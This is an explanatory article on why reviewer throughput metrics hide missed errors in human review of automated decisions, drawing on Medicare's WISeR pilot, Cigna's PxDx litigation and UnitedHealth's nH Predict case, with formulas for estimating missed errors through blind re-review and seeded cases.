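# Measuring accuracy alongside throughput in human review of automated decisions

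## What reviewers of automated decisions do and what is counted

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks what software has decided, or proposes to decide, about an individual case, such as an insurance claim, a benefit payment, a bank transfer or a medical scan. The software may be a large AI model or a short list of fixed rules. The reviewer's job is similar with either, because both make mistakes and in both cases the reviewer starts from a finished answer, which they accept or change.

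The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers human review of automated decisions effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, chiefly by preventing harm (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer or less severe. Neither definition includes speed, yet the figure that organisations most readily have is throughput, the number of cases a reviewer completes in a given time, such as an hour.

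WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, illustrates the reviewer's job. Since January 2026, it has applied in six states to a short list of treatments that the government suspects of waste, including keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors can request approval before providing one of these treatments, and a technology company under contract compares the request with Medicare's coverage rules. The aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but technology alone may not refuse them, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal and, as CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* specifies, confirm that the request fails the coverage criteria. Some states, including Arizona, impose a similar duty on private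 insurers (Arizona Legislature, *20-3103. Denial of claims; review of claims*).

The clinician has the visit notes, the scans, the record of earlier treatment and the coverage rules, and must either let the refusal stand or reverse it. CMS says that the clinician, not a machine, makes any recommendation to refuse. Whether that is true in a given case depends on what the clinician does with the file.

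Only refusals require a clinician's review here, so nobody reviewing this queue will notice if the software wrongly approves a treatment. Any figure about reviewers therefore describes only the cases that reach them.

### Review before, afterwards and by sample

The WISeR clinician reviews a case before the decision takes effect. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, in which a person can halt, change or override a single output while the harm is still avoidable. The EDPS regards this as the most consequential kind of oversight because it can still prevent harm. However, everyone has to wait for the reviewer, including people whose cases the software decided correctly.

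A review that happens before the decision takes effect can still come after the treatment. Doctors in WISeR may skip the advance request, and the contractor then reviews the claim after the treatment but before Medicare pays. A wrong refusal at that stage leaves someone with an unpaid bill, while a wrong refusal in advance can leave a patient without the treatment.

Some review happens after decisions are already in force. The familiar form is an appeal, which can correct one person's case, but only if that person knows something is wrong and has the stamina to object. Audits don't depend on complaints, and CMS says it will audit its contractors regularly. Reviewers may also find, over days or weeks, a pattern of errors showing that the software needs retraining or a rule needs rewriting. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a separate layer, systemic oversight.

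An organisation can review a sample of decisions when there are too many to check them all. The EDPS accepts this as practical for welfare payments or hospital triage, but lists several drawbacks. Review usually happens after the harm is done, and errors in cases outside the sample go uncorrected. If the software does badly on a small group of people, a sample may contain too few of them to show it. The EDPS also describes sampling as inherently retrospective, which seems too strong, because an organisation could hold back the sampled cases until someone had checked them. A manager can learn a good deal about the whole queue from a sample, but the review protects only the people whose cases are in it.

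### Four outcomes and a notation

A review can end in four ways, regardless of when it happens. The reviewer can approve a correct decision by the software, approve a wrong one, overturn a correct one, or overturn a wrong one. "Approve" here means agreeing with the software's decision, so when a reviewer approves a refusal, the claimant receives nothing.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer overturns |
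|---|---|---|
| **Software was right** | Correct approval | False overturn |
| **Software was wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

The table applies to yes-or-no decisions. When the software sets a sum of money, a reviewer may replace one wrong figure with another, and the organisation has to decide in advance how to count that.

N is the number of cases that reviewers handle in a period. The wrong-decision rate, p, is the share of those cases that the software got wrong, so the bottom row of the table holds Np cases. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches. Reviewers therefore catch Npd errors and miss Np(1 − d). Review takes t minutes per case, and a reviewer who does nothing else has a throughput of 60/t cases an hour, or 15 at four minutes a case.

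The overturn rate is the share of all N decisions that reviewers changed. It equals the sum of the two cells on the right of the table, caught errors and false overturns, divided by N.

A claim from 2021 shows how a reviewer can miss an error. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and the insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was "not medically necessary". ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that software had rejected the claim after checking the test against a list of accepted diagnoses, and that a Cigna doctor had then signed the refusal without opening the file. A second Cigna doctor upheld it. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna called the reporting distorted. It said the system uses simple code-matching,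 not AI, for about fifty low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and runs only after the patient has been treated. Those points are relevant to how much harm the system did, but van Terheyden's claim still belongs in the bottom left-hand cell because a doctor approved a refusal that the outside reviewer found to be wrong.

A reviewer may read a whole file and still accept a wrong answer. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because a machine produced it. The reviewer may stop looking for evidence against the answer, or may find such evidence and discount it. Reviewers can do this without being lazy or acting in bad faith. Someone who has seen a system be right many times has some reason to trust it, and someone who feels less expert than the system has more. But the reviewer's approval then adds no information, and the EDPS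 concludes that a decision reached this way is in effect automated. Experimenters have found the effect in experienced professionals, including radiologists.

Research on detection has older names for the four cells, but writers apply them differently. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with testing people who check AI work, calls a corrected error a "hit" and a true statement that the checker changed a "false alarm". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are themselves language models, uses the terms the same way. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. The plain names are safer because "false alarm" means a false overturn in the first two works and a missed error in the third.

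The detection rate is not enough to judge a reviewer by, either, because someone who overturns everything has a d of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test which scores only the errors caught will reward suspicion. *Beyond Accuracy* gives figures for an overseer that rejects 99% of the wrong recommendations but also 58% of the correct ones.

### What an ordinary dashboard contains

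Cigna also kept a monthly dashboard on the doctors who reviewed requests for treatment. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) examines two months of it from early 2022. In this part of the business, nurses rather than software flagged cases for refusal, but the doctors' task was similar. They received a proposed decision with a file and chose whether to approve or overturn it.

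The spreadsheet listed how many cases each doctor had handled and gave each doctor a percentage score. It also assigned a "handle time" to each type of case, such as four minutes for a request for advance approval. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the scores, so the reporters tried their own formula. They multiplied the number of cases of each type by the handle time, added the results, and divided by the hours the doctor had worked. The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within a point or two for all but one of the rest.

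Under that formula, a doctor who spent the day on advance approvals would score 100% by completing fifteen an hour. Debby Day, the doctor in the article's title, was ordered to score at least 70%, which for the same work means ten or eleven an hour, or a little under six minutes each. Wrong decisions count toward the score as much as right ones. Day told her managers this and asked how often appeals reversed the doctors' decisions. She says nobody would tell her. Cigna says that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, though it did not say where, and that the company does not use the dashboard to track how fast individual doctors work. It also acknowledged that managers might look at the figure when a doctor's numbers were far from those of colleagues.

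In the table's terms, a dashboard like this one shows N and something close to t. Many review systems also log the verdict, which adds the column totals for approvals and overturns. No log of reviewers' actions can show the split between the rows, because that depends on whether the software was right, and the reviewer's opinion on that is what is in question. So p and d stay unknown. Such a log would have recorded Van Terheyden's refusal as one completed case.

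The overturn rate does not show how accurate reviewers are. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, which means they overturned 5%. In a sample of 100 cases, the officers could have reached that rate by catching all five of the system's errors, by catching only five of 20 errors, or by overturning five recommendations that were correct.

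### Why organisations count speed

Throughput is appealing partly because case-handling software already records when a reviewer opens and closes a file, so measuring it takes almost no extra effort and the figures are available the same day. To measure accuracy, another competent person has to work through the case again, which may take as long as the original review. If the two disagree, someone must decide who was right.

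Managers also need the number to plan staffing, since N cases at t minutes each take Nt/60 hours. Cigna says the dashboard's main purpose is to make sure it has enough doctors for the work. Review also costs money. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process in the ordinary way, about as much as many of the claims were worth, and before the software was introduced Cigna had found it cheaper to pay the small ones.

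The better reason is that people are waiting. Under WISeR, a contractor normally has three days to answer a request, or two if delay could seriously endanger the patient's life or health. In the pilot's first months, reviewers and their systems fell behind. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS sent the New Jersey contractor a letter saying that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. The contractor accepted responsibility and said it had since dealt with most of the causes. In a survey by their own association, Washington State hospitals said that procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to be approved.

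The extent of the harm from the delays is less certain. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes both widespread delays and reports of patient harm, based on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. Hanson, using a later batch of the same records, notes that CMS's letters to the contractors do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Even so, a patient who waits two months for a correct approval has been badly served, and the case would count as a success if only accuracy were measured.

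Human review can fail when reviewers have a target for output and no measure of accuracy alongside it. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with what welfare recipients had declared and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many staff processed them without proper review, under internal targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

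Under WISeR's payment rules, CMS reduces a contractor's pay for late decisions and for inaccurate ones. CMS can identify a late decision by comparing two dates, but it has to audit the contractor's determinations against Medicare's coverage criteria to find the inaccurate ones.

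## Why reviews per hour can rise while missed errors go unseen

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a thought experiment to ask which of two analysts saved more time. Both receive the same page of company figures, drafted by an AI model. The first checks the page against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads the page, is satisfied with it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in place. A supervisor with only the log would have to pick the second analyst, who was faster and whose page would appear to have had no errors.

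The same thing can happen in a review queue. Caught errors, Npd, and missed errors, Np(1 − d), add up to the Np decisions that the software got wrong. If d, the share of errors caught, falls while the software stays the same, errors move from the caught group to the missed one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) is a theoretical paper about institutions, such as patent offices and courts, that have to review a growing volume of AI-assisted submissions. It points out that institutions observe only the errors they catch, and that their feedback responds only to those.

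Even caught errors can't be counted exactly from the log, because it mixes them with false overturns, where a reviewer reverses a correct decision. Naito's formulas leave out false overturns, and it is simplest to do the same at first.

### How detection depends on time

To work out what speed does to d, we need a rule that connects the two. Lijo borrows one from search theory, the mathematics of looking for a hidden target, which Bernard Koopman set out in 1946. Suppose that a file contains one error and the reviewer looks steadily, with no idea where it is. In any short stretch of time, the reviewer has the same small chance of coming across it, however long the search has already lasted. The chance that the error is still hidden then shrinks by the same proportion every minute, which gives the detection curve:

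d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/k)

Here t is again the minutes per case, and k is the mean time needed to find an existing error. A reviewer who searches for k minutes finds 63% of errors. Searching for twice as long raises that share to 86%, and searching for half as long lowers it to 39%. The early minutes add the most to the detection rate. With a k of four minutes, the first two minutes add 39 percentage points, while the seventh and eighth together add only nine.

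Lijo assumes that a case contains at most one error that matters, that the correction is right, and that the reviewer spends the full time on the case instead of stopping at the first problem. The curve also requires the chance of finding the error to be the same every minute, so reviewers neither tire nor learn where to look. It implies that a reviewer with unlimited time would find every error, but if some files lack the facts that would expose their errors, the real curve levels off below 100%.

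Real curves may have other shapes. A reviewer might need two minutes to understand a file and catch almost nothing before then. Or some errors might be obvious and others subtle, so that reviewers find the obvious ones almost at once and the rest slowly. An organisation that wanted to use the curve for planning would have to measure detection at several review speeds on its own cases.

### A worked example

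The figures in this example are invented. Software makes 10,000 decisions a week and gets 4% of them wrong, which is 400 errors. People review every decision, k is four minutes, and reviewers never overturn a correct decision.

| Minutes per case | Cases per reviewer-hour | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | 86% | 346 | 54 | 3.5% |
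| 4 | 15 | 63% | 253 | 147 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 39% | 157 | 243 | 1.6% |

Suppose the organisation cuts review time from eight minutes to two. Throughput quadruples, and the work takes 333 reviewer-hours a week instead of 1,333. Missed errors rise from 54 to 243, but the dashboard does not show them. It does show overturns falling from 346 to 157.

A manager who believes that the reviewers are as careful as before will credit the software for the drop in caught errors. If reviewers still caught 86% of errors, 157 catches would mean about 182 errors in all, or a wrong-decision rate of 1.8%. The software's error rate would seem to have fallen by more than half, when it is still 4%. Whether saving 1,000 hours justifies missing 189 more errors depends on how much harm each missed error does, but the manager doesn't know that more errors are being missed.

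In this example, the number of errors caught per hour also rises as review gets faster, from 0.26 at eight minutes a case to 0.47 at two, even though this measure rewards reviewers for finding errors. Reviewers find errors fastest in the first minutes on each file, so skimming many files catches more per hour than reading a few properly. Skimming would make sense for someone who only wanted to collect examples of the software's mistakes, but it protects the people in the queue poorly because the reviewer doesn't come back to a case after closing it.

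The number of caught errors can rise while review gets worse. Suppose reviewers have 667 hours a week, enough to spend four minutes on each of 10,000 cases, and the volume doubles to 20,000 with no new staff, leaving two minutes per case. The software makes 800 errors, of which reviewers catch 315, up from 253, and miss 485, up from 147. The dashboard would show more cases per hour, more errors caught and a smaller share of decisions overturned, all of which could be mistaken for improvement.

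The size of these effects depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Lijo tries alternatives from the Weibull family, which includes curves that start slowly and curves that flatten early. In the invented example, with the mean search time still at four minutes, reviewers with a slow start (a Weibull shape of 2) miss 17 errors at eight minutes, 182 at four and 329 at two. If they find the easy errors early and the others slowly (a shape of 0.5), they miss 54, 97 and 147. Misses rise with speed in both cases, but going from four minutes to two adds about three times as many with the slow start.

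A misleading dashboard can also change how people review. Lijo proves, for any detection curve, that reviewers who weigh the cost of checking against the cost of errors never check longer because they overestimate the software's accuracy. In a small experiment, Lijo had a language model check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, since the reviewer was a language model with costs written into its prompt. But the experiment isolates the effect of a false belief about error rates, and a manager who tells staff that the software is now wrong only 1.8% of the time would give them such a belief.

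### Two explanations for the same overturn rate

When there are no false overturns, the overturn rate is p times d, so a low value is as ambiguous here as it was for the Spanish police. In the invented example, reviewers make 157 overturns in a week when p is 4% and d is 39%, and the same number in a week when p is 1.8% and d is 86%. They miss 243 errors in the first week and about 25 in the second.

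If N is the number of decisions reviewed, p is the share that are wrong, and r is the share that reviewers overturn, the number of missed errors is N(p − r). The log shows N and r, but not how high p could be.

If overturns and minutes per case fell in the same week, and neither the software nor the mix of cases had changed, the fall in overturns is more likely to mean that reviewers are missing more errors than that the software is making fewer. But an organisation may well raise reviewers' targets when it installs better software, because it expects the software to make reviews faster. The two explanations are then hard to separate.

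Steady review times don't rule out a drop in accuracy either, because reviewers can pay less attention while still spending four minutes on each review. Naito, drawing on earlier research, notes that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. If so, d tends to fall as the software improves, and the overturn rate exaggerates the improvement. Suppose p really halves, from 4% to 2%, and d falls from 63% to 50%. The overturn rate drops by 60%, but missed errors drop by only about a third, from 147 to 100.

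False overturns can also hide missed errors. If the reviewers who spend two minutes a case also wrongly change 1% of the 9,600 correct decisions in their hurry, they add 96 overturns to the 157, for a total of 253. Careful reviewers who spend four minutes a case would have logged the same total. The overturn rate therefore stays level even though the faster reviewers miss 96 more errors and create 96 new ones.

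Only the right answers to some of the approved cases would tell these situations apart.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's PxDx system (for "procedure to diagnosis"), which refused Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, shows how short a review can become. In March 2023, ProPublica cited internal documents showing that Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours.

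One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours' work at the average of 1.2 seconds per claim. Former employees said that doctors signed the refusals in batches, and one former employee said that fifty took ten seconds. The average may therefore be the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it, and doctors may not have glanced at each claim. A monthly scorecard showed the doctors how fast they had cleared these cases.

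Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a May 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, it also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without giving another, and says doctors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In its public reply, Cigna adds that a physician can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code and have it paid automatically, and that providers in its network should not bill patients for the refused amount.

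If the average is roughly right, the doctors cannot have been reading medical records, and they must have caught almost none of the errors that only the record would reveal. With the invented k of four minutes, the curve gives a d of 0.5% at 1.2 seconds. The software had already compared the code with the policy, so a doctor who repeated that comparison would catch little except faults in the matching, even if k is far shorter for such a simple task, as Cigna could argue. The outside doctor who found van Terheyden's test justified had looked at the medical record.

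The review time doesn't show what share of the refusals were wrong. It would be the same if 1% were wrong, meaning about 3,000 people were wrongly refused payment, or if 20% were, meaning about 60,000. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it was meant to stop claims for unneeded or even harmful care. If the list of accepted diagnoses was good, the doctors had few errors to miss. The share also depends on what counts as an error, since a refusal can be correct for the code on the form but wrong for the patient.

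Appeals could have supplied some evidence of errors, but one Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. In May 2023, ProPublica reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Cigna how often patients appealed these refusals and won. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, pointed to Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to standard Medicare. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were reversed. If the reversals were right, at least 16% of all those refusals had been wrong. These figures come from a different kind of review, and Rodgers offered them only as a possible guide to PxDx. The 80% rate also can't be applied to refusals that weren't appealed, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal.

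Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The order repeats the 1.2 seconds as an allegation, which Judge Dale Drozd had to accept as true at that stage. It also finds that three of the six named plaintiffs never had a claim go through PxDx.

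Cigna argued that its doctors met the plans' requirement for a medical director's decision because they were the ones using the system. Judge Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A ruling of this kind does not decide the merits (*Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, Courthouse News, 2025). Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

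The case was still going in August 2026. Another plaintiff left that month, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and two of the original six remain. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the stipulation, the two sides asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on whether they may represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel suit in Connecticut seeks to represent everyone in the country whose claims went through PxDx. Cigna told Healthcare Dive that the Connecticut case was a baseless "copycat suit".

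The surviving California claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. The plaintiffs may be able to win without showing how many refusals were medically wrong, so even a full trial might not produce an estimate of p.

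## Deciding what counts as an error and estimating the ones reviewers missed

To count missed errors, an organisation needs a reference decision, meaning the answer it treats as correct when it scores a review, together with the procedure that produced that answer. No procedure is always right, and a poor reference decision can make reviewers seem more or less accurate than they are.

Relativity, which sells software for sorting documents in lawsuits, lets customers test an AI tool's predictions against the judgement of human coders. *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, a page in its user manual, explains that the test counts the coder's answer as correct whenever it differs from the tool's prediction. The page also warns that the test does not check for human error, and recommends separate quality checks on the coders.

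### Where the right answer comes from

The cheapest reference decision is a rule-based recheck, in which a clerk or a program compares the decision with the written criteria. It takes a few minutes per case and gives consistent answers that are easy to explain to a reviewer who disputes them. But it can't detect faults in the criteria or facts missing from the form. Cigna's refusal of Nick van Terheyden's claim would have passed a recheck against the company's list of accepted diagnoses, because the evidence that it was wrong was in his medical record. If a program does the recheck using the same rules as the original software, it will repeat the software's mistakes and find almost no errors.

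In some work, the right answer becomes known later. A customer reports that a transfer the bank let through was fraudulent, or a patient with a supposedly clear scan turns out to have a tumour. Using these outcomes to identify errors takes little expert judgement, but they can take months to appear, and someone has to link them to the original decisions. Often they appear for only one of the two verdicts. A bank finds out about frauds it let through, but may never learn whether a transfer it blocked was honest. Outcomes can also be misleading, since the tumour may have grown after the scan, and a patient who was wrongly refused rehabilitation may recover anyway.

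Decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether someone still needs nursing care, usually call for an expert panel. Each expert reads the whole file without knowing what the software or the reviewer decided, and records an answer before any discussion so that a senior colleague can't sway the rest. This is slow. Three experts who each spend 20 minutes on each of 600 files need 600 hours in total. That is nearly twice the 333 hours that reviewers in the invented example spend on a whole week's queue, at two minutes a case. Experts who trained together may also share a mistaken belief, and they can't take account of facts missing from the file.

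A common compromise is to have one experienced person re-review every sampled file and send the panel only the files where that person disagrees with the first reviewer. The panel can then reject any errors the re-reviewer flagged by mistake. It never sees errors that both people missed, so the error count still needs a correction for those.

### How serious, and how certain

Lijo defines an error as whatever the task's owner would send back. This excludes quibbles, but the error count then depends on who the owner is. An insurer might accept a refusal that the patient's doctor would call plainly wrong. Whoever writes the definition should therefore consult someone who can speak for the people affected, and finish it before anyone scores a case.

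Errors also differ in the harm they do, and a single total can hide that. A team that halves its missed errors by catching more wrong codes may have done nothing for the people at risk of serious harm. Three classes of severity are often enough. An error might be serious if someone goes without necessary care or loses money they can't do without, moderate if the person can put it right with effort and delay, and minor if it changes the paperwork but not the result. The scorer should assign the class from the facts of the case, without knowing which reviewer handled it.

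Experts sometimes disagree about whether a decision was wrong. A majority vote hides that disagreement, so it is better to keep disputed cases in a separate category and calculate the error rate with and without them. If experts examine 600 approvals, agree that 15 are wrong and split over another nine, the missed-error rate among approvals is 2.5% without the disputed cases and 4% with them. A reviewer can hardly be blamed for approving a decision that half the panel would also have approved. When several disputes concern the same point, the rule is often unclear and needs rewriting.

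It also helps to know how often two experts disagree when they review the same files separately. If they disagree on 3% of them, a missed-error rate of 2.5%, measured against only one expert, could largely reflect differences of opinion.

In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to document their testing criteria, sampling method and size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. It also asks them to log every decision that a reviewer overrides, with the reasons. Those reasons help later in judging whether the override was right.

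### Why appeals are a biased measure

Appeals can reveal little about the cases that nobody appeals, even though they seem to supply reference decisions without extra reviews, since somebody with authority has already looked at each appealed case again. A lawsuit over nH Predict, a program made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, illustrates this limit. The program compares a patient with records of about six million earlier patients and predicts how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility.

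In November 2023, the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses the company of overriding doctors with a model that it knew had a "90% error rate", and of counting on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. The 90% figure comes from appeals, which the plaintiffs say patients won more than 90% of the time, either in the insurer's own process or before a federal administrative law judge (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). UnitedHealth replied that it uses the tool only as a guide to the help a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions.

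Suppose both of the plaintiffs' figures are right and the 0.2% is a share of refusals. Out of 100,000 refusals, people appeal 200, and 180 of those refusals are wrong. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800, so the share of all refusals that are wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if those 99,800 are all correct, to 99.98%, if they are all wrong. In general, if a is the share of refusals that people appeal and r is the share of appeals that they win, the share of wrong refusals lies between ar and 1 − a(1 − r), assuming the appeals reach the right answer.

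More appeals narrow the range, but only slightly at realistic appeal rates. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that Medicare Advantage insurers together refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. At least 9.6% of the refusals, or over 300,000, were therefore wrong, but the upper limit is still about 98%.

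The gap between 0.2% and 12% is a reason for caution. Joanne Barrows and Susan Hagood's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, gives the same 0.2% figure, so it probably didn't come from UnitedHealth's own records. It may also be a share of all policyholders, most of whom have no refused claim to appeal.

As with the Cigna figures, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Appealing also depends on things like having a doctor who will write a letter, a relative with time to make calls, or a bill too large to pay. Some of the people with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be corrected without information about the people who didn't.

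The outcome of an appeal can also be a poor reference decision for that case. A patient may win by supplying a document the first reviewer never had, even though the original refusal was reasonable given the file. A patient with a good case may also lose. Lokken's family lost several appeals and then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year, until his death. If the plaintiffs are right about his care, a count based on appeals would record a wrong refusal as correct. Tetzloff's wife won her appeal, but the insurer later stopped paying again, so an analyst also has to decide whether to count patients or refusals.

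Potter also describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the program projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. A manager who scores staff this way uses the software's answer as the reference decision, so approving a wrong prediction counts as good work.

The case is still at the evidence-gathering stage. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth followed its plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and who oversees it, but not its source code. The order leaves for later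 whether the program made coverage decisions. It also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could mean that the program led to too many refusals, or that staff had previously approved too many claims.

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent a wider class of patients and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have moved, because on 1 September she extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose other extensions (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group filed an answer in which it denies the main allegations and points out that the court has not certified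 a class (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

### Blind re-review of approved cases

The most direct way to find missed errors is to check the cases that reviewers approved. In the invented example, reviewers who spend two minutes on each of 10,000 cases overturn 157 decisions and approve 9,843. An organisation can estimate how many of those approvals are wrong as follows.

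1. List every approval from the week and let a computer pick 600 at random. The first 600, or the 600 easiest to retrieve, won't do.
2. Mix in some overturned cases. A re-reviewer who knows that every file in the pile is an approval knows the first verdict too.
3. Remove the first reviewer's name, verdict and notes. If possible, remove the software's answer as well, since it can mislead a second person as easily as the first.
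4. Have an experienced re-reviewer decide each case, with enough time to read the whole file.
5. Send the disagreements to a panel or a third person, who decides which are real errors.
6. Divide the confirmed errors among the sampled approvals by 600, and multiply by the number of approvals.

If 15 of the 600 approvals are wrong, the error rate is 2.5%, which implies about 246 missed errors among the 9,843. The true number, which we know because the example is invented, is 243. Adding the 157 errors caught to the estimated 246 missed gives a total of about 403 for the week, so the wrong-decision rate p is about 4% and the detection rate d is about 39%.

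Another random sample of 600 might have contained ten wrong approvals, or 20. The 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the organisation drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from roughly 140 to 400 missed errors, which corresponds to a d of 28% to 53%. That is wide, but it would be enough to disprove a manager's belief that reviewers catch 86% of errors and miss about 25 a week.

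This interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson method. It extends further above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate because an estimate close to zero can be too low by more than it can be too high. According to its manual, Relativity uses the same method for the "elusion rate", the share of documents set aside as irrelevant that are actually relevant. The elusion rate is document review's equivalent of the share of approvals that are wrong.

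The organisation needs about four times as many files to halve the width of the interval. If 60 of 2,400 approvals were wrong, the estimate would still be 246, but the interval would be about 190 to 320. A team that can't re-review that many files in a week can pool four weekly samples of 600, as long as the software, the cases and the pace of review stayed much the same.

So far, the example has assumed that the re-reviewer finds every error in the sample. If the re-reviewer misses a fifth of them, the 15 confirmed errors are 80% of those present, so the sample probably contains 15/0.8, or about 19. The estimate for the week rises from 246 to 308, and its interval becomes roughly 175 to 500. On the example's detection curve, a re-reviewer needs about 6.4 minutes a file to find 80% of errors, so the 600 files take about 64 hours.

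The organisation can estimate what share of errors the re-reviewer misses by testing that person with known errors or having someone else repeat part of the work. Either method is likely to underestimate that share. The errors left among the approvals have already got past one reviewer, so they are probably harder to spot than average, and the re-reviewer may miss more than a fifth of them.

Mistaken accusations push the estimate the other way. If nobody confirms the disagreements and the re-reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of correct approvals, about six of the 600 will look like errors when they aren't. Where s is the share of real errors that the re-reviewer finds, f is the share of correct approvals that the re-reviewer wrongly calls errors, and m is the measured rate, the corrected rate is:

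(m − f) / (s − f)

With m at 2.5%, s at 80% and f at 1%, this comes to 1.9%, or about 187 missed errors. When real errors are rare, even a small f can greatly change the estimate, so it is worth paying a third person to check the few disputed cases.

Skipped files can also distort the result, because a re-reviewer may put difficult cases aside and never return to them. If that happens to 40 of the 600 files, and ten of the 40 are wrong, the re-reviewer finds 15 errors in 560 files, or 2.7%, when the true rate is 25 in 600, or 4.2%. Relativity strongly recommends judging every document in the sample, because its calculation leaves out skipped documents. If some files can't be judged, the organisation can calculate the rate once with all of them counted as errors and once with none.

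### Seeded cases

Another approach is to put cases with known errors into the queue and see how many the reviewers catch. These seeded cases measure d directly because the organisation already knows the right answers. They take little reviewer time, though someone has to prepare them.

Suppose that an organisation seeds 200 wrong decisions and reviewers catch 78. Then d is 78/200, or 39%, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 46%. To estimate how many real errors reviewers missed, the organisation also needs the number they caught in the same period. If they caught 157, and that is 39% of all the real errors, there were about 403 in total and reviewers missed about 246. The interval for d gives a range of about 180 to 330 missed errors.

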